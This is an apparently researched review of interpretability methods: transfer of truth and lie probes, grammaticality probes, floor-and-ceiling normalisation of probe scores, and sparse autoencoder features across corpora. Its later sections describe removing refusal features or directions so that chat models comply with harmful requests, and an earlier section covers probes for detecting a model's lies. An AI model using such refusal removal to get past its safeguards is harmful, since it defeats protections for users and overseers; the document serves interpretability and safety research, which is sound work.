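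The most direct evidence for a shared direction in the same study is a single probe trained on all the domains together, which performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. This shows that one direction can separate true from false in every domain tested, but not that true and false texts differ along the same direction in each. Suppose they differ only along the first axis in dataset A and only along the second in dataset B. The probe $(1,0)$ works only on A, and $(0,1)$ works only on B. The probe $(1,1)$ works on both, even though the two differences share no axis. On a dataset C where true and false texts differ only along a third axis, it would score 0.5.

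So the informative test is to leave the target dataset out of training. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the individual probes, but so did a probe made by adding up the individual probes' weights, as in the example with A and B.

Ying and colleagues found similar evidence when they shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama along different truth directions and measured the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers. Shifting along directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while shifting along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

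### Training on several datasets

Cho and colleagues also held out the target dataset, training on three others at a time, and got more encouraging results. The table gives the average AUROC over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
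| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

No examples from the target dataset were used in training, so the sum of unrelated directions can't easily explain the gains in the lower five rows. At least some of what these probes detect must be common to several datasets. This shared signal is not necessarily truth, because SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both built from multiple-choice questions and may share other cues. The averages also exclude HaluEval, the dataset with the reversed scores. The GPT-2 models may have gained so little because they are smaller than the others or because they are the only ones without instruction training.

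Joint training worked here but not in the seven-dataset study, and the reason is unclear. The earlier study included mathematics and used the models' own answers. Cho and colleagues also fitted their probes differently, first reducing the activations to the five dimensions most closely related to the labels. For Qwen2-7B probes trained on TruthfulQA, this step alone raised transfer from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. A probe on the full activations has more weights than training examples, so it can easily fit patterns peculiar to one dataset. Running both fitting methods on both collections would show how much of the disagreement is due to the fitting method.

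### Removing shortcuts from the labels

Correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, and these differences can vary between datasets. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to keep their probe from relying on such differences. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right.

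| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Right |
| Correct | False | Wrong |
| Incorrect | True | Wrong |
| Incorrect | False | Right |

Because all four rows have equal numbers of examples, neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own. The team trained on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval, without its background passages, and on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure entities. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict directly whether an answer was correct.

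| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, ordinary labels | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six tests, and by an average of 0.05 across all six. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama. One would expect this pattern if the ordinary probes were using shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

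However, the scheme does not remove the shortcuts completely. If correct answers tend to be short, the added word is usually right when "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one. A linear probe that reads length and the added word separately can't use this combination, but a network with hidden layers can, and all the probes in the table are such networks. The best comparison may therefore be with the linear probes that Bhandari and colleagues trained on the same new labels. The strongest kind of linear probe averaged 0.63 over the six tests, compared with 0.67 for the networks trained on the new labels and 0.62 for those trained on ordinary labels. The two sets of networks also read activations at different tokens, as the team points out, so the change of labels may not explain all of the 0.05 difference between them.

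### Grammaticality probes

Probes for whether a sentence is grammatical have transferred more consistently. They need only a judgement of the whole sentence, whereas probes for syntactic structure need a treebank.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes for 25 models on sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook. They tested the probes on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, each covering one kind of contrast. They counted a probe as successful if it was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

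They also trained probes on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested them on all 40. For probes that read the end of the sentence, leaving out pairs of training and test datasets that cover the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 points on average. Accuracy was about 7 points higher within a phenomenon than between phenomena, so the probes also pick up something specific to the phenomenon.

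Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe that appears to detect grammaticality could be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim therefore trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points for any model. Probes trained on plausible sentences also lost only about 1 point on implausible ones. The probes detected no ungrammaticality just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical.

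Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used a larger change of text between training and testing. They trained probes to tell 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes also worked on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks, where they separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. This is fairly strong evidence of transfer, because the errors in BLiMP, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, are very different from shuffled words. The probes were worse than probability at spotting implausible sentences, as expected if they detect grammar rather than plausibility.

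Probes trained on English also transferred to other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for sentence probability. Wang and colleagues pooled their news and book sentences for training, so the results do not show whether a probe trained only on 1989 news would work on nineteenth-century novels. Splitting the training set by source could easily test this.

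The contrast between grammar probes and truth probes comes partly from the different standards used to judge transfer. In Li and Kim's five strongest models, the successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy in English. The TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.2-1B had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68 on three datasets, or roughly 57% to 63% accuracy with a well-placed cut-off, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Most researchers would call that poor transfer for a truth probe, but it might well pass the 5-point test for grammaticality. Grammar probes still seem to be ahead, because their scores did not reverse as truth scores did on HaluEval.

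### When the probe reads the corpus

The style of a text is easy to read from activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict a passage's genre from Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over the passage. On machine-written passages in five categories, such as narrative, instructions and code, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.98, averaged over categories. On web texts in eight categories, which overlap more, it reached 0.71. The same classifiers did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so the model's training had made genre easier to read. This control does not show whether the classifiers rely on vocabulary, layout or something more abstract.

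Such a signal can pass for the property under study when labels are unevenly distributed between corpora. Suppose a researcher pools 100 encyclopedia sentences, 90 of them true, with 100 forum sentences, 10 of them true. A probe that gives every encyclopedia sentence a score of 1 and every forum sentence a score of 0 knows nothing about truth. A randomly chosen true sentence comes from the encyclopedia and a false one from the forum in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both come from the same corpus and tie. The AUROC is

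$$0.81+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.18)=0.90$$

Within either corpus it is exactly 0.5. The probe would score 0.10 on a collection with the opposite proportions, and the researcher could mistake this for a discovery about how the model represents truth.

The remedy is to include the same proportion of true sentences from each corpus and to report the AUROC for each corpus separately. This is especially important in joint training, which pools datasets. When Azizian and colleagues plotted activations from their seven datasets in two dimensions, most datasets formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. A classifier given only the text can show how much of a score such cues could explain, as the next section describes.

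### Different topics in the same format

When the label coincides with the format of the prompt, even perfect transfer can be weak evidence that a probe detects what the label describes. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained linear probes to detect lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The prompts for lies invited the model to play a fiction game, and the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations.

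A probe that detected only the fiction-game wording would also have scored 1.000, because every lie had this wording and no honest answer did. Nyoma raises this problem and proposes the stricter test of training on the fiction game and testing on lies from a bluffing game. Scores were at least 0.965 at every layer tested, which is also consistent with the probe using a surface cue, since the wording of a prompt is available from the first layer on.

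The transfer among truth types in the study by Ying and colleagues is better evidence, because true and false statements shared a prompt and the format could not reveal the label. But for four of the five types, one language model wrote the statements and then turned true ones into false ones using the same set of strategies. A probe that detected traces of this rewriting instead of truth could also transfer from definitions to fiction. The team varied the rewriting to reduce this risk, and some of the probes also worked on lies that the model itself had produced in other experiments.

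A better lie-probe experiment would pair every topic with every format and include both lies and honest answers in each pairing. Researchers could then train the probe on geography in the fiction game and test it separately on history in the fiction game, geography in the bluffing game and history in the bluffing game. If scores fell only when the format changed, the researchers would know that the probe depended on the format.

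## Telling a changed representation from less informative text

Suppose a probe scores 0.64 on one corpus and 0.40 on another. The model may represent the property less well in the second corpus, or the text there may contain less information about it. Refitting the probe on the second corpus shows whether the original direction caused the lower score, but if the refitted probe still scores 0.40, both explanations remain possible.

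### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To separate the two explanations, Garg recalculates the floor and the ceiling for each corpus. The scores are R² values, which measure the share of the variation in a target that a prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

The researcher first specifies the target $T$, the full input $I$ that the model receives, and a restricted part $O$ of that input, which contains only simple cues. Then

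$$\text{floor}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)},\qquad \text{ceiling}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

where $\text{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variation in the target that remains among inputs with the same simple cues. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from $O$, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from $I$. A model computes its activations from $I$, so no probe can do better than the ceiling on average. A probe can do worse than the floor, but its score is evidence of something beyond the simple cues only if it exceeds the floor.

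The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{R^2-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The same formula gives the share of the gain that transferred attention kernels kept, with the context-free baseline as the floor and the matched kernel's score in place of the ceiling.

### An experiment with known answers

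An exact floor and ceiling can't be calculated for ordinary text, so Garg trained transformers on a statistical task where both can be calculated from how the data are generated. Each input gives the results $x_i$ of 32 studies of the same effect, along with sampling variances $\sigma_i^2$ that measure how noisy each result is. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that is not in the input. To predict the overall effect well, the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from the scatter of the results and weight the studies accordingly.

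The main target for the probes was the logarithm of the studies' total precision:

$$T=\log\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$$

The simple cues are the sampling variances alone, so the floor is the best score possible without looking at any results.

Garg then tested the trained models on noisier studies, in which sampling variance made up a median of 71% of the total variance instead of 31%. These are the values for the largest model:

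| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Normalised score U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The normalised scores come from

$$\frac{0.64-0.01}{0.82-0.01}\approx0.78,\qquad\frac{0.40-0.09}{0.47-0.09}\approx0.82$$

The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, although R² alone would suggest that the model had lost more than a third of what it represented. The best possible predictor's R² would also have dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The small rise in U is well within the variation between five runs, whose standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.08. Probes for $\tau^2$ itself showed the same pattern, with R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 and U rising from 0.84 to 0.85.

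The model's predictions were still worse on the noisier data, with 12 times the error. Its error rose from 1.03 to 2.1 times that of a reference predictor that knows $\tau^2$. No predictor could match that reference using only the model's input, and Garg did not calculate the lowest attainable error, so it is unclear how much of the excess is due to the model. The model may still represent the total precision about as well as before but combine it badly with the results.

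An estimated ceiling can also be misleading. When Garg used linear predictors throughout, the ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, and U was 0.95 instead of 0.78. Someone with only the linear estimate would have thought that the model had recovered nearly everything on the original data. The conclusion about the noisier data still held, because U was 0.96 there.

### Two ways to lose headroom

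Garg shows that the headroom measures how much the best guess about the target changes once the rest of the input is available:

$$\text{headroom}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[T\mid I]\mid O\right)\right]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

It can therefore vanish for two reasons. One is weak target sensitivity, where the target hardly depends on anything beyond the simple cues, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. For example, a probe might test whether a verb is in the past tense, with the verb's spelling as the simple cue. In a corpus where nearly all the verbs are like "walked" and "went", the spelling alone is enough to identify the tense, so a high score is no evidence that the model uses context to work it out.

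Under weak identification, the target does depend on something hidden, but the input contains little information about it, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. For example, "put" and "cut" look the same in the present and the past. In a novel, the neighbouring sentences usually make the tense clear, but in a corpus of shuffled sentences, "They put the children first" could be in either tense, so a low score on that corpus is not evidence against the model.

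The noisier studies raised the floor by 0.08 and lowered the ceiling by 0.36, so most of the lost headroom between them was due to weak identification.

Probes can also recover similar shares of the headroom when their raw scores are very different. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on several datasets. The probes reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13, so they recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

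### Text-only floors for place and date probes

For published language-model probes, Garg trained simple predictors on n-grams, which are short sequences of letters or words from the input. The predictors used the same training examples as the probe, so computing this floor requires no access to the language model. Garg could not estimate a ceiling, because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training examples don't contain. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

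The floor has a slightly different meaning here, because the model receives only the letters of a name and the formal definition would make the floor and the ceiling nearly the same. In practice, this floor measures what a simple predictor can learn from the training examples, and the rest is what the language model adds through its knowledge or computation.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed names and headlines to Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from the last token's activations. They took the results as evidence that the models have basic ingredients of a world model. The table compares their scores with baseline scores based on sequences of two to four letters, listing the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 70-billion second.

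| Target | Spelling floor | Probe R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

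The probes for world and US places clearly recover more about location than spelling alone does, but those for New York City do not, probably because many names there contain a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark had already found a weakness at the city scale. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0.5 is chance. When they left a whole borough out of training, this error rose from 0.26 to 0.43 for the largest model. Leaving out a country in the world data raised it from 0.07 to 0.16.

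A simple predictor explains 45% of the variation in the headlines' dates from their letters, even though the headlines span only ten years. For text spanning a century of changing vocabulary, the baseline that a date probe has to beat could easily be higher.

### Truth and user attributes

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that large models represent the truth of statements along a linear direction. Garg found that n-grams predict truth at about chance on most of the paper's datasets, but with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99 on two that compare numbers. In those two datasets, the wording of the numbers nearly determines the answer.

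A transfer check needs a floor measured across the same two datasets. Garg trained the n-gram classifier on the source dataset and tested it, unchanged, on the target. The classifier scored 0.49 when trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the truth probes scored 0.97. The resulting U of 0.94 is good evidence that the probes were not just using the wording.

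In another transfer, from "larger than" to "smaller than", the n-gram classifier had an accuracy of 0.00 because every cue it had learned now indicated the wrong answer. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored only 0.07. U is meaningless with a floor this far below chance, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

The results for user attributes are much less favourable to the probes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that displays a chatbot's internal model of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Garg compared the accuracy of the underlying probes with that of an n-gram classifier:

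| Attribute | N-gram classifier | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the differences in the first two columns of scores are within the classifier's margin of error. With a floor of 0.98, one percentage point is half the headroom, so a U calculated from these scores would be mostly noise.

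Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, which explains why the attribute is so easy to read from the words. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the chatbot has a model of its user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute, because the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Training and testing the activation probes on the same two sets of conversations would show whether they had learned that style too.

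### How the choice of cues changes the verdict

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the place and death-year probes against a different floor, based on static word vectors. These vectors summarise which words tend to occur near each other, and each word has the same vector in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, a little lower than the spelling floors.

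Vectors that each represent one Wikipedia article scored much higher, at 0.79 for places and 0.80 for death years. On the same items, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.90 and 0.82. With these vectors as the floor and a ceiling of 1, U would be about 0.5 for places and 0.1 for death years, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 with the spelling floor. The sets of items differ somewhat, because only 89% of the places and 63% of the people have such a vector, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.46 to 0.1.

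It is debatable whether article vectors count as simple cues. Each vector is already matched to the right person or place, which Llama-2 has to work out from the name, and the vectors are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that such vectors contain maps and timelines because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and how often two words for times occur together depends mainly on the interval between the times. Comparing the model with article vectors tests whether it represents more than which words occur together. That is closer to the dispute about world models than the spelling floor, which tests whether the model knows more than can be inferred from the name.

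Garg recommends choosing the cues before looking at the probe's score and, if no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors, ordered from poorer to richer cues. Some recent studies use several. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its authorship probes with letter sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the model's own input embeddings.

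Researchers can also choose text on which simple cues fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes models for the capabilities a request calls for, and includes 220 requests with misleading wording. For these requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two classifiers that used only the text.

Even when probes do better on average, the text alone may be enough to predict some properties. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for the steps in a model's reasoning did better overall than classifiers given only the words. For steps that break a problem into parts, however, the classifiers did slightly better, because models tend to introduce those steps with stock phrases.

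### Control tasks and conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed an earlier, related problem, which is that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. Only a probe that memorises words should succeed. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points, while a probe with a hidden layer had only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

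The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this check, but the check has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

Selectivity is also hard to compare between corpora. A probe's predictions of random tags are no better than chance for words missing from its training data, so a test corpus with many such words lowers the control score and can raise selectivity even when the model has not changed.

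Conditional probing is closer to Garg's method. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to measure what activations add to a baseline such as the word's vector before any context comes in. Scoring the two separately and subtracting can mislead. Activations that encoded only the parts of speech that the word itself leaves open would score worse than the word alone, because most words have one usual part of speech. They therefore gave the baseline to both probes:

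$$\text{gain}=\text{Perf}([B;H])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where $B$ is the baseline, $H$ the activations, and $0$ a placeholder of zeros. In ELMo, an older language model, the second layer had seemed to contain 0.04 bits less information about parts of speech than the first. With conditional probing, the difference was 0.02 bits.

This method measures the gain over a baseline but doesn't estimate the headroom, the largest gain the text allows. On Garg's noisier studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom, estimated with the same linear predictors, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The share recovered therefore stayed at about 95%, although the fall in gain alone would have suggested a worse representation.

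### When the ceiling is unknown

Setting the ceiling to 1 is a cautious choice for a single score, but it is not cautious when comparing two corpora. Take invented scores of 0.60 on news and 0.45 on old letters, with a floor of 0.30 for both. If the true ceilings are 0.80 and 0.55, U is 0.6 on both corpora:

$$\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.80-0.30}=\frac{0.45-0.30}{0.55-0.30}=0.6$$

If both ceilings are set to 1, U falls from 0.43 to 0.21, so the model appears to represent the property about half as well in the letters. The text-only floors for published probes are useful, but they aren't enough to tell whether the representation has changed or the text is less informative.

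One partial substitute is to train a strong model on the task itself. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) fine-tuned one copy of a model on texts with their labels and another on the labels with an empty input. The difference in how well the two copies predict the labels measures, in bits, how much information the model can use from the text. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT could use more information from one standard dataset than from another that covers many genres.

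However, a model trained mostly on modern text may process old letters poorly and so underestimate the ceiling. The probed model's U would then be too high, which could hide a real decline. People could provide a second estimate by labelling the letters from exactly the passages the model receives, provided that other annotators have already established the right answers from the complete letters.

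The only evidence that normalisation correctly explains a drop under a known shift comes from models that read lists of numbers and have at most 794,000 parameters. In language, a change of corpus usually alters many cues at once, and there is no formula for the right answer to check against.

Even an accurate U would describe only what a probe can extract from the activations. A model need not use the information that a probe finds, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge about their own probes. A model could have the same U on news and on old letters but use the information only when processing news. Testing for this would require changing the activations on both corpora and comparing the effects on the output.

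## Finding features and circuits again on new text

A researcher who trains a probe chooses the property to look for in advance, so a new corpus can change only how well the probe performs. An SAE is trained without a chosen property, and a circuit search is guided only by a set of prompts. Repeating either method on new text can yield different features or connections even when the model is unchanged, but repeating it on the same text often does too.

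### How an SAE chooses its features

The standard loss for an SAE adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, for example, allowed 100 out of 65,536. For an activation $h$, such an SAE computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

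The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one vector per feature, and the SAE adds up the vectors of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2$ over the training text.

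Because an SAE's dictionary is limited, the text it is trained on can affect which features it learns, even if the model represents the concepts equally well. As an invented example, suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature for harmful requests would lower the squared error by 4 wherever it is active, and a feature for chemical formulas would lower it by 1. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a harmful request and one in 1,000 to a formula, the average error falls by 0.0004 with the first feature and by 0.001 with the second, so training favours the formula feature. In a chat corpus where each makes up one token in 1,000, the reductions are 0.004 and 0.001, so training favours the feature for harmful requests.

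### The difference a random seed makes

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. To measure how much the dictionaries differ, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

An algorithm matched the features of two SAEs by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

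Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. A researcher who found this feature in only one of two corpora might easily have concluded that the corpora differed in legal content.

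The overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older penalty overlapped more, and earlier studies had reported over 90% for small SAEs of that type on GPT-2. Researchers therefore have to measure the overlap for the SAEs they are using instead of subtracting a fixed 30%.

Suppose a researcher trains four SAEs on news and four on old letters, each with a different seed. This gives 12 pairs within a corpus and 16 pairs between corpora. If the average overlap is 42% within a corpus and 36% between corpora, changing the corpus lowers the overlap by 6 percentage points. Someone with one SAE per corpus would see only the 36% and might report that nearly two thirds of the features depend on the text.

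Using the same seed for both corpora to avoid this problem could make the corpora look more similar than they are, because SAEs may end up alike simply from starting with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that something like this happened in a study that matched features across the layers of Gemma 2, because every SAE in the public collection it used had started from the same seed.

In the Pythia experiment, the most frequently active features tended to appear under every seed, while the rarest tended to appear under only one. A feature for an archaic expression or a piece of chat slang will probably be rare in at least one of the corpora. The choice of seed therefore has the most effect on the features that a comparison of periods or styles is likely to study.

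Matching features one by one may also be too strict a test. Hu and colleagues note that subspaces can be reproducible even when individual features are not.

### Web text, chat text and refusal

Researchers used the refusal direction to test whether the training text matters. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work had shown that a single direction in activation space can control this. Adding the direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

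In a 2024 case study, researchers trained two SAEs on the activations of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, taken from the Pile for one and from a large collection of chatbot conversations for the other. All other settings were the same. The table shows how much of the variance in the activations each SAE explained.

| SAE trained on | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
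|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did about 6 or 7 points better on its own kind of text than the other SAE. The difference was much greater for refusal. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than the chat SAE did with one. The Pile SAE's closest single feature seemed to respond to harm in general, including words like "bomb", whereas the chat SAE had a feature for the end of a harmful request.

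The researchers then repeated the training on the base version of Qwen. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so in this case the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

They trained only one SAE per corpus and model, so another seed might have given the Pile SAE a better feature for refusal, or the chat SAE a worse one. A ratio of more than 32 to 1 is hard to attribute entirely to the choice of seed, but nobody knows how much the ratio would vary from seed to seed.

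### Feature drift between base and chat models

Other experiments in 2024 had more encouraging results for SAEs. SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B also worked on the chat versions, except on unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of an early Gemma model, whose weights differed a lot between the two.

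Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. They trained SAEs on web text for the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each. Switching to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same text added another 2–3%. Unexplained variance hardly rose for the Qwen models, which the team attributes to the amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

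The team found that similar activations in base and chat models, the usual explanation for successful transfer, only partly explain it. When both versions of a model processed the same web text, their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. The base SAE still reconstructed many of these chat activations fairly well, with a squared error only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. However, the features active in the two models had an overlap of just 0.1 to 0.5 at these tokens.

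Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They claim that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, changes when existing features are active more than it creates new ones. The evidence for changes in existing features is stronger than the evidence that new features are rarer. The team had picked tokens where the activations differed, so some change in the active features was to be expected. A dictionary learned from the base model can only describe the chat model in terms of the base model's features, so it would not list any new ones.

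Their test of refusal is more convincing. Using an SAE trained on web text for Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 features that most strongly separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. Removing a combination of these features lowered the safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1. This score is the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier labelled safe. When they selected the features with the base model instead, the score fell only to about 0.7. The two selections shared just five features.

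This fits the earlier case study quite well. An SAE trained on web text can require dozens of features to control refusal, where an SAE trained on chat may need only one. Whether the finding holds on web text therefore depends on whether the researcher wanted a recognisable feature or a set of features that together control refusal.

### Training on the model's own text

To avoid the influence of outside text, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text that each model generated itself. They gave the model only the beginning-of-text marker and collected about 100 million tokens for most models. They hypothesized that training on text unlike a model's own training data makes SAEs unstable and gives them "fake features", which reflect the data and not the model.

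They trained two SAEs on each corpus, with different seeds, and counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 with that of its match in the other SAE. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model, the SAEs shared 29.1% of their features when trained on the model's own text and 12.8% to 22.3% when trained on three collections of instructions. SAEs trained on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B shared 22.9%, so using machine-written text was not enough to produce the higher overlap.

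Against ordinary web text, the method did worse:

| Model | Shared features, own text | Shared features, the Pile | Shared features, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text did not come first in any of the five rows. The team suggests that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models learned, while the corpora the models generated were too narrow. The first tokens of the generated texts covered only 0.4% to 21.5% of a model's vocabulary.

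On other measures, the SAEs trained on the models' own text usually did better. They did better in 12 of 18 text classification comparisons. They also had fewer fake features, which the team defined as features active on more than 10% of random input, for all of the seven models except the two Pythia models. The team did not check whether individual features were easier to interpret, and did not test chat models.

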